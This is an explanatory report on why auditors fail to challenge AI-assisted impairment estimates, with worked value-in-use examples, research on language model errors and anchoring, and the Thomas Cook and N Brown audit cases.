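# Over-reliance on AI-Generated Accounting Estimates: Why Reviewers Fail to Challenge Impairment Assessments and What Helps

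## What accounting estimates are, how impairment is tested, and where AI comes in

Over-reliance on AI-generated accounting estimates occurs when reviewers accept a figure that an AI system helped to produce, even though the figure is wrong or nobody has done the checking it needed. An accounting estimate is an amount in financial statements that nobody can measure exactly because it depends on assumptions, usually about the future. Impairment is a typical case. A company must write an asset down when its book value exceeds the amount the company can recover from it, and that amount depends largely on forecasts. Finance teams now use AI to help make these forecasts, and auditors use AI to test them. Hardly any research deals directly with AI-generated impairment figures, so most of the evidence on how reviewers treat them comes from studies of auditors working on other estimates, people in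 other professions and laboratory volunteers.

### What counts as an estimate

A bank statement shows how much cash a company holds, but no document shows how much a bank will lose on its loans or what a brand will earn over the next ten years. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. The definition of an estimate in its auditing standard *AS 2501* covers measurements that generally involve subjective assumptions and uncertainty, as well as decisions not to recognise something. A conclusion that an asset needs no write-down is therefore also an estimate, even though it adds no new number to the accounts for anyone to notice.

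The PCAOB staff's *Audit Focus* (2025), a guidance series aimed mainly at auditors of smaller companies, lists impairments, credit losses and asset valuations among the common examples of accounting estimates. For credit losses, a bank has to set aside an allowance for loans that will go bad before it knows which ones. The international standard IFRS 9, which took effect in 2018, and its US counterpart both use expected-loss models to set this allowance. Regulators and bank auditors wanted the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the international auditing standards, to concentrate on the resulting audit problems before IFRS 9 took effect, according to the IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions*. Asset valuations vary in how much estimation they need. Some financial instruments trade in identical form every day, so anyone can look up the price. For others, the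 holder has to work from trades in similar instruments or from inputs that nobody can observe in a market.

Management makes these estimates, not the auditor. *Auditing Accounting Estimates*, from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), describes how management selects a method and applies it using assumptions and data. Any of these can be at fault, but a reasonable estimate can also prove inaccurate, as when a company forecasts 3% growth on good evidence and a recession follows. Auditors assess whether an estimate followed the accounting rules and was reasonable in the circumstances. A bad estimate is harder to spot than a bad sum because the reviewer has to compare it with a range of defensible answers instead of a single right one.

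### The impairment test

Companies that report under international standards test assets for impairment under the IFRS Foundation's *International Accounting Standard 36 Impairment of Assets* (2004), or IAS 36. The test compares an asset's carrying amount with its recoverable amount. The carrying amount is the asset's value in the books after depreciation and any earlier write-downs. The recoverable amount is the higher of value in use and fair value less costs of disposal, because an owner can choose whether to keep the asset or sell it. Value in use is the present value of the cash flows the company expects from the asset. Fair value less costs of disposal is roughly what a sale in the market would bring after legal fees and similar costs. If the carrying amount is greater than the recoverable amount, the difference is an impairment loss.

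Suppose a factory is recorded in the books at £100 million. The company could sell it for £85 million after costs, and it estimates the value in use at £104 million. The recoverable amount is the higher of the two, £104 million, so the factory is not impaired and has £4 million of headroom. If every forecast cash flow were 5% lower, value in use would fall to £98.8 million. That is still more than a sale would bring, so the company would have to book a loss of £1.2 million.

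Many assets earn nothing by themselves, so companies test them in groups. A cash-generating unit is the smallest group of assets whose cash inflows are largely independent of those from other assets, and deciding which assets belong in it takes judgment. IAS 36 has an example of a bus company with a contract to serve five routes, one of them at a significant loss. Because the company cannot drop that route, the unit is the whole company, and revenue from the other four routes counts towards recovering the cost of the buses on the fifth.

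Goodwill always needs this treatment because it produces no cash flows of its own. It is the part of the price of an acquired business that the buyer cannot assign to any identifiable asset. Companies must test it every year, within the units that benefit from the acquisition. A company may reuse last year's calculation if the unit has hardly changed, the headroom was substantial and the chance of a shortfall now is remote. For most other assets, a company works out a recoverable amount only when it sees a sign of trouble, such as results well below budget, a rise in interest rates that would push up the discount rate, or a stock-market value below the book value of its net assets.

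Estimating value in use requires most of the judgment. The cash flows come from budgets that management has approved, ordinarily for no more than five years. Beyond that, the company extrapolates with steady or declining growth, at a rate no higher than the long-term average for its products, industry or country. It excludes savings from restructurings it has not yet committed to, gives greater weight to external evidence, and compares its earlier forecasts with actual results. The discount rate is pre-tax and reflects the return investors would demand for similar risk. A company may forecast further ahead, assume rising growth or exceed the long-term average if it can justify doing so. The justification is usually written, so the memo accompanying an impairment model can matter as much as the model.

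A write-down normally cuts profit in the year the company books it. Companies can never reverse a loss on goodwill, though they can reverse losses on other assets if circumstances improve, according to the IFRS Foundation's summary of the standard, *IAS 36 Impairment of Assets* (2026). Managers therefore have some reason to prefer assumptions that leave headroom.

The US test for goodwill, in Topic 350 of the Accounting Standards Codification (ASC 350), uses only fair value, not value in use. A company compares the fair value of a reporting unit, which is an operating segment or a part of one, with the unit's carrying amount including goodwill. It writes off any shortfall, up to the amount of the goodwill. A company may skip this calculation if a qualitative assessment puts the likelihood of a shortfall at 50% or less. In practice, the two measures are more alike than they sound, because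 few reporting units have a market price. Companies therefore often estimate fair value by discounting forecasts, as they do for value in use, but with the assumptions a market buyer would make instead of their own.

### Who prepares the figure and who reviews it

Someone in the company's finance team builds the model and drafts the memo, and the chief financial officer approves them. The audit committee, a group of board members who also oversee the external auditor, may ask questions. The resulting figure is management's estimate, whether or not AI helped to produce it.

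The external audit team then checks the model, starting with its most junior members. Audit associates, most of them in their first few years, trace inputs to documents and test calculations. A senior manages the daily work and reviews the associates' papers. Associates and seniors together are the junior staff. A manager reviews the file and handles the harder areas, and the engagement partner is responsible for the audit opinion. On listed companies, an engagement quality reviewer, usually a partner from outside the team, looks at the significant judgments before the firm issues its report. For a large impairment test, the team may also bring in a valuation specialist. PCAOB staff note that some smaller firms now require both the engagement partner and the quality reviewer to look at the estimates. But the more senior reviewers mostly see the model through papers that someone more junior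 prepared.

Everyone on the audit team must exercise professional scepticism, which means keeping a questioning mind and critically assessing evidence, whether it supports or contradicts management. Scepticism should lead the auditor to challenge the estimate by testing it against contrary evidence or other assumptions and acting on the result. This is difficult even without AI because the auditor nearly always begins with management's number in view. PCAOB staff warn that auditors may anchor on that number and give too much weight to whatever confirms it.

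Both the US standard and its international equivalent, the IAASB's *ISA 540 (Revised)*, allow three ways of testing an estimate, separately or in combination.

The auditor can test management's process by evaluating the method, checking the data, and asking whether the significant assumptions have a reasonable basis and are consistent with market information, past results and assumptions elsewhere in the accounts. An assumption is significant if, for example, a small change in it greatly changes the result, or if it is open to bias. Growth and discount rates usually meet both criteria. For the factory, the auditor might ask why revenue should grow by 4% a year when it has shrunk for the last three years. Redoing the arithmetic does not answer that question, but PCAOB staff commonly find teams at auditors of smaller companies that did only that, or only questioned management.

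Alternatively, the auditor can develop an independent estimate, either a figure or a range, to compare with management's. Strictly speaking, this estimate should not rely on the figure under review, but PCAOB rules let the auditor use some of the company's data, assumptions or methods if the auditor tests them. For example, an auditor might keep the company's model and change only the growth rate. The more the auditor reuses, the less the two figures are likely to differ. If the auditor develops a range, a wide enough one will contain almost any answer, so both standards limit it to reasonable outcomes supported by sufficient evidence.

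Later events are the remaining source of evidence. If the company sells the factory for £70 million in February, a value in use of £104 million in December looks very doubtful, unless something changed in between. Such clear evidence is rare with impairment, because audit reports tend to come out within a few months of the year end, and a few months of trading show little about cash flows over decades.

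### Two places where AI enters

AI can help produce the company's figure, or it can be part of the tool the auditor uses to check it. Over-reliance means something quite different in each case.

When a company's finance team uses AI to prepare an estimate, the auditor receives the output as management's estimate and may not know that AI contributed. An auditor who accepts it too readily has failed to challenge management, which was a problem before AI. When the audit firm uses its own AI to check the estimate, the output may contradict management. The auditor can over-rely on this output too, by accepting it without investigation when it is wrong. But an auditor who dismisses a correct output may drift back towards management's figure and leave the company's error in place because they trusted AI too little. A finding that auditors gave little weight to AI is therefore reassuring if the AI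 produced a doubtful forecast, but worrying if the AI correctly flagged one. This means that the results of an experiment on one situation don't automatically apply to the other.

Both can occur on the same audit. If the two systems share an underlying model, agreement between them proves less than it appears to.

On the company's side, the evidence so far comes mostly from surveys. The most direct is BDO's *Beyond adoption* (2026), a poll of 200 finance leaders, which O'Bannon (2026) covered on 5 November in *AI Moves Into High-Stakes Financial Judgments, Raising the Bar for Governance*. In the poll, 99% said their organisation uses AI to generate or inform at least one estimate or judgment that its external auditor reviews. Only 49% had the documentation and processes to explain and substantiate all their AI-assisted outputs, yet 95% felt very or somewhat prepared to explain AI-generated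 figures to the auditor and provide supporting evidence. These answers are compatible, since "somewhat prepared" is a low bar and "all" outputs a high one, but many of these companies evidently expect to explain figures that they cannot fully document. Most respondents (86%) were concerned that over-reliance on AI could reduce human judgment.

The 99% figure is decent evidence that AI is used in estimates at most of the companies BDO polled, but it is no evidence that AI writes most impairment tests. "Inform" could cover a system that generates the whole cash-flow forecast or a chatbot that summarised a market report for the analyst who then made the forecast, and one such use anywhere in the accounts is enough to count. BDO names impairment assessments among the areas where finance teams apply AI, but its summary has no separate figure for them. BDO also sells audit and advisory services,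 so it has a commercial interest in the message that companies are adopting AI faster than they can support it.

Other sources point the same way but have similar weaknesses. KPMG (2026), which also sells audits, projected from a May survey that 93% of US companies would be deploying or scaling AI in their finance functions within 18 months. Perhaps more tellingly, Rakesh Shaunak, chief executive of the audit firm MHA, says in City AM's *AI-enhanced deception* that clients' finance teams increasingly use AI to draft explanations and technical position papers, including preliminary assessments of accounting treatments. For impairment, this would include the memo that justifies the assumptions.

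Auditors use AI widely, but often only for supporting tasks. According to ITPro's *KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme*, the research firm Gartner found in August that 93% of audit leaders used AI in some way, but only 30% used it for audit testing or scripting code. Research, brainstorming risks and drafting reports were more common uses. This is changing at the largest firms. In a November press release, KPMG (2026) announced the US rollout of a system whose AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own) automate routine tasks and write first-pass documentation, while auditors direct and review. More than 500 teams worldwide had used it in 2026. Junior staff would increasingly review first drafts of working papers instead of writing them. Bloomberg Law's *KPMG to test advanced AI agents in next phase for audits* describes the plan closest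 to impairment, a pilot in which one agent directs others on work that includes auditing the values of equipment and warehouses.

KPMG's UK firm went furthest, with a 2026 trial called Project Exponential. The fullest account is The Irish Times' *AI asked ‘better questions’ than KPMG accountants in pilot audit of effectiveness* (2026), which reprints a Financial Times report. KPMG deployed more than 100 agents on the financial statements of an unnamed company in the FTSE 250, an index of medium-sized British listed companies, while its accountants carried out the normal audit. The agents gathered and analysed data, documented the work, suggested next steps and drafted conclusions. Two partners, a director, senior managers and junior staff built and ran the agents. People set the objectives, supplied information about the business and previous audits, checked the work periodically and challenged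 the conclusions. An audit partner signed off the experimental audit, but KPMG did not rely on it for its actual audit opinion.

Cath Burnet, KPMG's UK head of audit, said the agents had gone much deeper than the regular team in several cases and had asked better questions in some. KPMG also saw clear time savings. But one agent failed to match a set of regulations to the company's documents, and a human had to step in. Burnet also said that the technology was not yet available at the scale needed for thousands of audits and that few companies had clean enough data. KPMG still plans to extend the project to as many as 20 larger audits, and its rival PwC has run parallel audits of its own.

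Clients' boards are less confident in AI. In October, the Centre for Public Interest Audit, a policy group for large audit firms, found that 23% of audit committee chairs had limited confidence in it. The Centre also recorded concerns about AI, including over-reliance by auditors.

The KPMG trial shows that agents can take part in every phase of a large audit under close supervision. It is much weaker evidence that their judgments were right. KPMG, which gave the favourable verdict, built the system and hopes to sell it, and The Irish Times doesn't report error counts or results for impairment or any other estimate. Burnet said that KPMG can trace the agents' work in the documents down to individual characters and timestamps. This record lets a reviewer see where a growth rate came from, but the reviewer still has to judge whether the rate is believable.

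## How an AI-generated impairment figure can be wrong and look right

An impairment model can have correct arithmetic and still give the wrong answer, because most of the result depends on a few assumptions about the distant future. AI systems can now produce both the model and a well-written memo defending those assumptions, so correct arithmetic and good writing give a reviewer little evidence that the figure is right.

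### The value-in-use calculation

The calculation adds up the cash flows for the five forecast years and a single number for everything after them, the terminal value (TV), all discounted to today:

Value in use = CF₁/(1+r) + CF₂/(1+r)² + CF₃/(1+r)³ + CF₄/(1+r)⁴ + CF₅/(1+r)⁵ + TV/(1+r)⁵

TV = CF₅ × (1+g)/(r−g)

CF₁ to CF₅ are the cash flows in years one to five, r is the discount rate and g is the long-term growth rate. CF₅ × (1+g) is the cash flow in year six. Dividing it by r − g gives the value, at the end of year five, of all cash flows from year six onwards, assuming they grow at g for ever. The formula only works if r is greater than g.

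Suppose a cash-generating unit has a carrying amount of £150 million. It should produce £10 million in cash in year one, growing by 3% a year to £11.3 million in year five. An AI system drafts the impairment test with a discount rate (r) of 9% and long-term growth (g) of 2.5%. The terminal value is £177.5 million, worth about £115 million today, and the five forecast years add about £41 million. The first row of the table gives the result, and the other rows change only r and g.

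| Discount rate (r) | Long-term growth (g) | Value in use | Share from terminal value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 2.5% | £156.4m | 74% | £6.4m headroom |
| 9% | 2.0% | £147.7m | 72% | £2.3m impairment |
| 10% | 2.0% | £129.1m | 69% | £20.9m impairment |

Lowering the growth rate from 2.5% to 2% would cause the company to report a loss. The change barely affects the cash flow in year six, but it widens the gap between r and g from 6.5 points to 7, and the formula divides by that gap. Raising the discount rate also widens the gap and reduces the value of the first five years' cash flows. With growth left at 2.5%, a discount rate of about 9.3% would use up the headroom.

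To keep things simple, the example assumes that selling the unit would bring in less than its value in use, that each year's cash arrives at the year end, and that the company uses one forecast instead of weighing several scenarios. IAS 36 requires a pre-tax discount rate, so r and the cash flows are both pre-tax here. In practice, companies often start from the after-tax returns that investors earn and work back to a pre-tax rate. Someone who skips that step and applies an after-tax rate to pre-tax cash flows will usually overstate value in use.

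A reviewer who rebuilds the spreadsheet will find that, in every row of the table, the formulas work, the totals add up and the first-year cash flow agrees with the budget. To choose between the rows, the reviewer needs evidence about r, g and the forecasts.

A wrong assumption may not look odd either, because competent people disagree widely. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared valuation models that different professional analysts had built for the same companies. The median gap between two analysts' discount rates was 1.47 percentage points. Raising or lowering the example's 9% discount rate by that much, with growth at 2.5%, gives a value in use of about £128 million or £202 million. Some of the analysts used data from different years, which would explain part of the disagreement. But in all 14 comparisons of share-price estimates based on data from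 the same year, the estimates differed by more than 10%.

### Five kinds of faulty output

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, lists five kinds of deficiency in language model output in its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026): hallucinations, omissions, distortions, faulty reasoning and inconsistencies. The guidance is for audit firms that build their own tools, but a memo from a company's finance team can have the same faults. The FRC's worked examples are about board minutes and sales contracts, so the cases below, about the £150 million unit, are hypothetical.

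A hallucination is information the model has made up. The memo might support 2.5% growth by citing an industry report that doesn't exist, or a real report that contains no such figure. This is probably the easiest fault to catch if someone looks up the source.

Omissions are harder to catch. Suppose the memo lists the unit's new orders but leaves out that a large customer has given notice, which is recorded only in the board minutes. If that customer accounts for 5% of the cash flows, value in use falls to £148.6 million and the unit is impaired. Every sentence in the memo is true, so checking it against its sources won't reveal the omission unless the reviewer knows about the customer from somewhere else.

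A distortion misrepresents the meaning, emphasis or implications of real information. For example, a trade body might forecast that its industry will grow by 2% a year and give 2.5% as an optimistic case. If the memo presents 2.5% as the forecast, a junior auditor who looks for the number in the trade body's report will find it and may check no further.

Faulty reasoning can start from correct facts. The memo might describe a 9% discount rate as cautious because the company borrows at 6%. Both figures could be accurate, but lenders take less risk than owners, so the loan rate doesn't show what return investors would want from this unit.

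Finally, an output can contradict itself or an earlier output produced from the same documents. The memo might discuss growth of 2.0% while the spreadsheet uses 2.5%. The discount rate might be 9% on Monday and 10% on Tuesday, which a reviewer who sees only Monday's version cannot notice. Some models also change their answer just because a user questions it. Results can also depend on the model used. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) found that different language models scored the same company earnings calls differently. Scoring a call is a different task from valuing a business, but if valuations vary in a similar way, a finance team that tries several models could choose among their answers.

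The FRC attributes these faults to basic limits of the technology. Language models reproduce patterns in text without truly understanding it, depend on their training data, and can take in only so much material at once. A model may therefore miss a crucial caveat on page 90 of a long budget pack. In systems that pass work from one step to the next, a small error at one step may also grow at the next. If one AI agent summarises the budget, another picks a growth rate from the summary and a third writes the memo, a caveat that the first agent omits is unlikely to reach the memo.

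### How management's optimism gets into the figure

Some errors come from what people give the system. Even an AI system that follows IAS 36 perfectly starts from management's view, because the cash flows come from management's budgets. If the budget assumes 3% growth in a unit that has never grown by more than 1%, the system may discount the resulting cash flows without making any mistake. At 1% growth over the five years, and with the original 9% and 2.5%, value in use would be £146.3 million and the company would have to book an impairment loss.

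The wording of the prompt can also skew the memo. If the finance team asks the system to "draft a memo explaining why no impairment is needed," a good system will write a persuasive but one-sided case. Asking whether the unit is impaired, and for the evidence each way, at least leaves the answer open. An auditor who receives only the finished memo can't tell which prompt the team used.

An outdated memo can also introduce errors. The FRC gives the example of an auditor who uploads a prior-year memo containing facts about the company that are no longer accurate, so the AI gives priority to the wrong things and its output lacks important considerations. In an impairment test, the AI might reuse a discount rate from the old memo that was set when interest rates were lower. The new figure would then agree with the old one, which a reviewer might find reassuring.

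No one seems to have measured this effect in impairment tests, but Hu and Zhao (2026), in *Fin-Bias*, studied something similar with investment ratings. They collected 8,868 reports by stock analysts, each of which gave the analyst's rating of the company in its first sentence. Of these ratings, 72% were bullish and only 26 were bearish. Hu and Zhao asked language models for their own ratings, once with the first sentence included and once without it. GPT-5 agreed with the analyst 87.4% of the time without that sentence and 94.6% with it. GPT-4's agreement rose from 89.5% to 95.9%.

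One sentence in a report of about 4,000 tokens (chunks of text, often shorter than a word) therefore moved the answers noticeably. Following the analyst didn't produce good forecasts here, although it isn't always a mistake, since an expert's opinion is evidence. When the models saw the rating, their answers matched later stock performance only about 33% of the time, roughly as often as the analysts' did and no better than guessing among three categories. The 87.4% agreement without the explicit rating may matter more for impairment. The model may have reached the analyst's conclusion so often because the rest of the report already leaned that way. If so, deleting the conclusion from last year's memo before giving it to an AI system would remove only a little of management's influence.

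An experiment on earnings forecasts suggests that starting from someone else's number can make an answer look better while making it less accurate. In *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) had 13 language models forecast companies' next-quarter earnings per share from their quarterly reports. In one version the models gave a forecast directly, and in the other they gave only an adjustment to the analysts' average. Asking for an adjustment raised the share of forecasts within the range of the analysts' own from 41.1% to 59.5%, but it also raised the average error against actual earnings. The models saw the analysts' average in both versions, so the difference came from how the question was set up. A reviewer who judged these forecasts by whether they fell within the analysts' range would have preferred the less accurate set.

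### How accurate AI estimates are

People would not necessarily do better. Managers can be biased, analysts disagree, and a person can overlook the customer who gave notice as easily as a machine can.

The strongest evidence for machine estimates is about insurance and predates the current generation of language models. Insurers have to estimate what the past year's accidents will eventually cost them, although some claims take years to settle. They also have to report what they pay in later years, so researchers can check how good the first estimate was. Ding, Lev and colleagues (2020), in *Machine learning improves accounting estimates*, trained statistical models on the records of US insurers and tested them on later data, from 2006 to 2008. Random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, worked best for most types of insurance. The models used data such as premiums,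 claims and payments so far, at first without the managers' estimates.

The models' estimates were more accurate than the managers' in four of the five types of insurance, with one exception in 2008. The biggest improvement was in workers' compensation, where the models' average error was 59% smaller than the managers' in 2006 and 27% smaller in 2008. For private and commercial car insurance, it was 4% to 24% smaller. For commercial multi-peril policies, which cover a business against several risks, the models' error was smaller in 2006 and 2007 but 26% larger in 2008. Ding and colleagues suggest that the financial crisis may have disrupted the usual pattern of payments.

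For homeowners' insurance, managers' estimates were more accurate than the models' in all three years. Insurers pay about 73% of these losses in the first year, which leaves less to predict. Managers also know which claims came from catastrophes and which from ordinary damage, a distinction missing from the models' data.

Giving the models the managers' own estimates generally made them more accurate, evidently because the managers knew useful things that were missing from the data. The managers also tended to overstate losses, and Ding and colleagues discuss incentives to do so, such as lower taxable income. With impairment, managers are usually tempted to understate the loss instead, but a model that learned from actual outcomes could in principle correct for either bias.

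Impairment offers few outcomes to learn from. An insurer has many similar claims and eventually finds out what they cost, whereas a business unit with goodwill is close to unique and nobody ever observes its value in use. The company can compare its forecasts with the cash that came in, but in the example nearly three-quarters of the value lies beyond year five. The insurance results are good evidence for machine estimates of things like loan losses or warranty claims, where there are many similar cases and reliable records, but much weaker evidence for estimates of a factory's terminal value.

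There appears to be no published test of how accurately language models estimate impairment. The closest is a benchmark that Lu and colleagues built from 1,001 professional valuation workbooks. They gave 24 AI agents three years of a company's accounts and any management guidance, and asked for a full valuation with forecasts, a discount rate, a discounted cash-flow model and a short memo. Computer checks tested mechanical points, such as whether the balance sheet balanced. The benchmark assessed matters of judgment by comparing some figures with the range that professionals use, and another AI model graded much of the rest against written criteria. The researchers also gave 55 people the same kind of task and scored them the same way.

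All 24 agents did better on the mechanics than on the judgment, with a median gap of 26 percentage points. The best, Claude Fable 5, scored 53.4 out of 100 overall. Senior analysts averaged 88.3, junior analysts 66.0 and finance students 43.2. The seniors were almost as good at judgment as at mechanics, so the judgment items weren't simply harder for everyone. But Fable 5 took about 20 minutes, compared with more than three hours for the people, and it passed 78% of the judgment items while the juniors passed 59%. It probably scored lower than the juniors overall because the benchmark gives more credit for excellent work than for adequate work. Developers have released stronger models since the July test, so AI may already be able to score higher.

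The agents defined free cash flow correctly in 98% of cases, but they separated spending that maintains a business from spending that expands it in only 2%. Impairment tests under IAS 36 depend on that distinction, because value in use excludes spending to enhance an asset and the extra cash that spending would bring. The agents tested how the result would change with operating assumptions, such as sales growth or margins, in only 9% of the valuations.

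The agents also chose round discount rates more often than the professionals did (40% were multiples of half a percentage point, compared with 12%). In the example, with growth at 2.5%, a rate of 9% leaves £6.4 million of headroom and a rate of 9.5% produces a £4.8 million impairment. The agents' ranking of companies by risk agreed with the professionals' about as well as the professionals agreed with one another, but the agents' rates were too coarse for a decision as close as the one in the example.

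Extra training did not fix this. When Lu and colleagues trained a model on successful attempts at the task, its valuation score rose by 8.4 points but its score for assumptions fell by 4.9. The researchers concluded that the model had learned where professional figures usually lie, but not the judgment behind them. A reviewer is unlikely to question a growth rate in the usual range, even when that judgment is missing.

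The earnings forecasts are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The best of the models Wang and colleagues tested beat the median analyst only about 40% to 43% of the time, even though the models had the latest quarterly report and the analysts had made their forecasts before it came out. These models were fairly small and freely available, and much less capable than the best models of 2026. Next quarter's earnings are also much easier to check than cash flows over decades.

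### When it is reasonable to accept the figure

How much checking an AI-generated estimate needs depends largely on how close it is to the carrying amount. If the unit in the example had a carrying amount of £100 million instead of £150 million, every row of the table would leave at least £29 million of headroom. With growth at 2.5%, the discount rate would have to rise above 12.5% before the company had to book a loss, and that rise is larger than the gap between most pairs of analysts in Lu and colleagues' comparison. A reviewer would still need to confirm that the cash flows were realistic and that nothing large was missing, but could reasonably accept a discount rate of either 9% or 9.5%.

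A good record on the same kind of estimate is also a strong reason to trust a model. If an insurer's model has predicted workers' compensation costs well for ten years, the insurer can reasonably rely on it, and the auditor has past results to test. That trust should weaken when conditions change sharply, as they did in 2008. A model's past success may then be least useful during the periods when impairment tests matter most, because companies are more likely to need write-downs at such times.

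The current evidence doesn't justify accepting the figure based only on the AI's output when a unit has thin headroom and no such record. The reviewer needs support from outside the model and its memo for the growth rate, the discount rate and the forecasts. If reasonable alternative assumptions give values both above and below the carrying amount, the reviewer can't tell from a correct spreadsheet whether the company should report a loss.

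## How auditors tested estimates before AI

Auditors often failed to challenge management's estimates before companies used AI to produce them. An auditor who accepts a wrong AI-generated figure today might also have accepted it from a person's spreadsheet. Interviews, enforcement cases and inspection results give some idea of how large this older problem is.

### Checking the model piece by piece

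Griffith, Hammersley and Kadous (2015), in *Audits of Complex Estimates as Verification of Management Numbers*, interviewed 24 very experienced auditors to learn why audits of estimates still had problems after auditors and regulators had invested heavily in improving them. They found mainly that auditors tend to verify management's model one piece at a time instead of judging whether the estimate as a whole is reasonable. In an impairment test, that means checking the first year's cash flow against the budget, tracing the growth rate to an industry report, comparing the discount rate with a benchmark, redoing the arithmetic, and accepting the estimate if every piece passes.

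These are all sensible tests, but assumptions that pass separately may still conflict. Suppose a retailer can achieve its forecast growth only by opening new shops, but its forecast capital spending doesn't cover them. An auditor who compares the growth with an industry report and the spending with last year's accounts could accept both. To notice the conflict, someone has to consider what the business would look like if all the assumptions came true at once.

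Griffith and colleagues attribute the practice more to institutional pressures than to careless individuals. One of these pressures is probably documentation. An auditor can easily show an inspector that a growth rate matches a published report, but documenting and defending the view that a whole forecast is unbelievable takes much more work. The study's interviews with 24 people are good evidence of how auditors work and how they explain it, but not of how often they accept a bad estimate.

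Testing more of the same process can also falsely reassure auditors. If the finance team's papers omit a customer's notice to leave, checking twice as many of those papers won't reveal it. Mauldin and Wolfe (2014), in *How Do Auditors Address Control Deficiencies that Bias Accounting Estimates?*, used an experiment to examine whether auditors recognise that a larger sample from a biased process is not enough, and which other tests they choose. Auditing standards require a test that can find the omission. For example, the auditor could start from the board minutes or customer correspondence and work back to the forecast.

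### Why management's figure tends to survive

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a number already seen. For the unit with a carrying amount of £150 million, management proposed a 9% discount rate and 2.5% long-term growth. An auditor working alone might have chosen a 10.5% discount rate, which would produce an impairment of about £23 million. After seeing management's 9%, the same auditor might ask only whether it is too low and settle on 9.5%, which would produce an impairment of less than £5 million. The auditor would have challenged the estimate and changed the result, but most of the £23 million impairment would go unrecorded.

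Auditors may also stop looking once they have an explanation that sounds right. Journal of Accountancy's *Biases jeopardize audit quality* cites 2010 research in which as many as a third of auditors did not always corroborate what clients told them. It also cites a 2013 review by Messier, Simon and Smith, who found that even experienced auditors fail to seek more evidence when a client's explanation seems plausible, and tend to give it too much weight. This research covers analytical procedures, in which auditors investigate unexpected movements in the accounts, such as a jump in profit margins. It doesn't cover impairment memos, but an auditor who reads a plausible account of why sales will recover faces a similar temptation.

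Testing against a range can also leave management's figure unchallenged. If the auditor considers any discount rate from 8.5% to 9.5% reasonable, the value in use of the £150 million unit could be anywhere from about £145 million to £170 million. That range easily includes management's £156.4 million, but it also includes values that would require a write-down. An auditor who checks only whether management's figure falls within the range will accept it. Whitehouse (2017) reported in Compliance Week that auditors were scrutinising the risk of management bias but paying less attention to imprecise measurement, which makes such ranges wide.

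Valuation specialists can help with a discount rate, but someone still has to consider how it fits with the forecasts. The Journal of Accountancy advises auditors to ask whether the specialist's model suits the circumstances and whether the assumptions management supplied are reasonable. If the audit team leaves the discount rate to the specialist and the specialist leaves the cash flows to the team, both may fail to judge the estimate as a whole.

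Auditors do all this while working with managers who want a particular answer and whose company pays the audit fee. Client pressure can be a reasonable-sounding request to look at the calculation differently, as in the N Brown case below, and doesn't have to involve a threat.

### Goodwill at Thomas Cook

The travel company Thomas Cook collapsed in September 2019. Its auditor, EY, later admitted serious breaches in its work on goodwill in the 2017 and 2018 accounts (FRC, *Sanctions against Ernst & Young LLP and Richard Wilson*, 2025). Goodwill was £2.6 billion, about 40% of the group's total assets. More than £1 billion of it belonged to the UK tour business and came mostly from mergers with MyTravel and Co-op Travel, according to Taylor's *Special Report* in Travel Weekly.

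The UK business had to earn enough in future to support that goodwill. EY relied on Thomas Cook's own forecast for 2018, which had the business growing at more than six times the rate in an independent forecast for the sector. The FRC found that EY and its engagement partner, Richard Wilson, had not applied enough professional scepticism to corroborate management's assumptions properly in either year. It considered the 2018 failings particularly serious because trading was getting worse.

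Thomas Cook wrote off none of its UK goodwill in those two years. In March 2019 it had to revise its UK forecasts, and it then wrote off all of that goodwill, more than £1 billion. Taylor notes that the 2017 balance sheet showed net assets of only £280 million. The same write-off in 2017 would have left the group with liabilities far greater than its assets.

EY did examine the goodwill. Wilson told MPs, in evidence published by the UK Parliament, that the team had "looked very hard in particular at the UK tours business". This is compatible with the FRC's findings, because a team can spend many hours on a model without finding good evidence for its growth rate. The audit also had an independence problem. The Irish Times' *EY fined £4.9m in UK over Thomas Cook audits before 2019 collapse* (2025) reports that EY allowed a restructuring partner with a close business relationship with Thomas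 Cook's finance chief to join the 2018 audit team. That partner worked on whether the group could stay in business, not on the goodwill.

The later write-off doesn't prove that the 2017 and 2018 figures were wrong, and the FRC did not claim they were. The gap between the company's forecast and the independent one is stronger evidence of a poor audit, because EY should have investigated it whether or not the company later collapsed. After discounts for admissions, EY's fine was £4.875 million and Wilson's was £105,000. The FRC mentions no AI in its findings, and these audits were done years before language models could draft a usable impairment memo.

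### Inside the N Brown audit

KPMG's audit of N Brown, an online clothing retailer, for the year to February 2022 is documented in more detail. The assets tested were intangible assets and property, not goodwill, but N Brown used the same kind of value-in-use calculation. It tested the whole group as one cash-generating unit with a carrying amount of £400 million. The group's stock market value was only £168 million, a warning sign that the assets might be impaired.

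The FRC's *Final Settlement Decision Notice* (2025) records the headroom in successive versions of management's model:

| Date in 2022 | Version | Headroom |
|---|---|---|
| 18 February | First model | £95m |
| 5 April | After the audit team raised errors | £59m |
| 19 April | New method | £449m |
| 21 April | After the partner's first comments on the new method | £121m |
| 5 May | Final version, after more corrections | £56m |

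KPMG's team challenged the first model and found a wrong tax rate, too little capital spending and cash flows from projects that had not started. Then, on 18 April, a senior person at N Brown emailed the audit partner, Anthony Sykes, to suggest a different method. This person wrote that the existing method was "giving us a harder position" and that, rather than get into the detail, it would be better to step back and consider whether the method suited a business that lends to its customers.

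N Brown sold mostly on credit and borrowed against the money its customers owed. The old method treated this borrowing as financing and left it out of the calculation, while the new one treated it as working capital and included it in the cash flows. Sykes told KPMG's technical department that he thought management was wrong, but he did not forward the email. The department accepted the new method.

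According to the FRC, the change should not have affected the headroom once the model also included the interest on the borrowing and a matching discount rate. The model left the interest out, and the team didn't notice. The team had redone the calculations and checked the formulas in the revised models, but the audit file contained no assessment of how the new method affected the headroom. It also contained no evidence that anyone had considered whether proposing a new method while the auditors were pushing the headroom down might be a sign of bias.

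The discount rate looks like a case of anchoring, although the FRC doesn't use the word. Management used 15.2%. KPMG's valuation specialists built their own rate from market evidence and got 10.7%, before any allowance for the risk that the forecasts were too optimistic. The specialists and the audit team then treated the whole 4.5-point difference as that allowance. Management had allowed only one percentage point for the same risk. The specialists produced a range of 14.5% to 16%, which included management's rate because they had used that rate to set the range.

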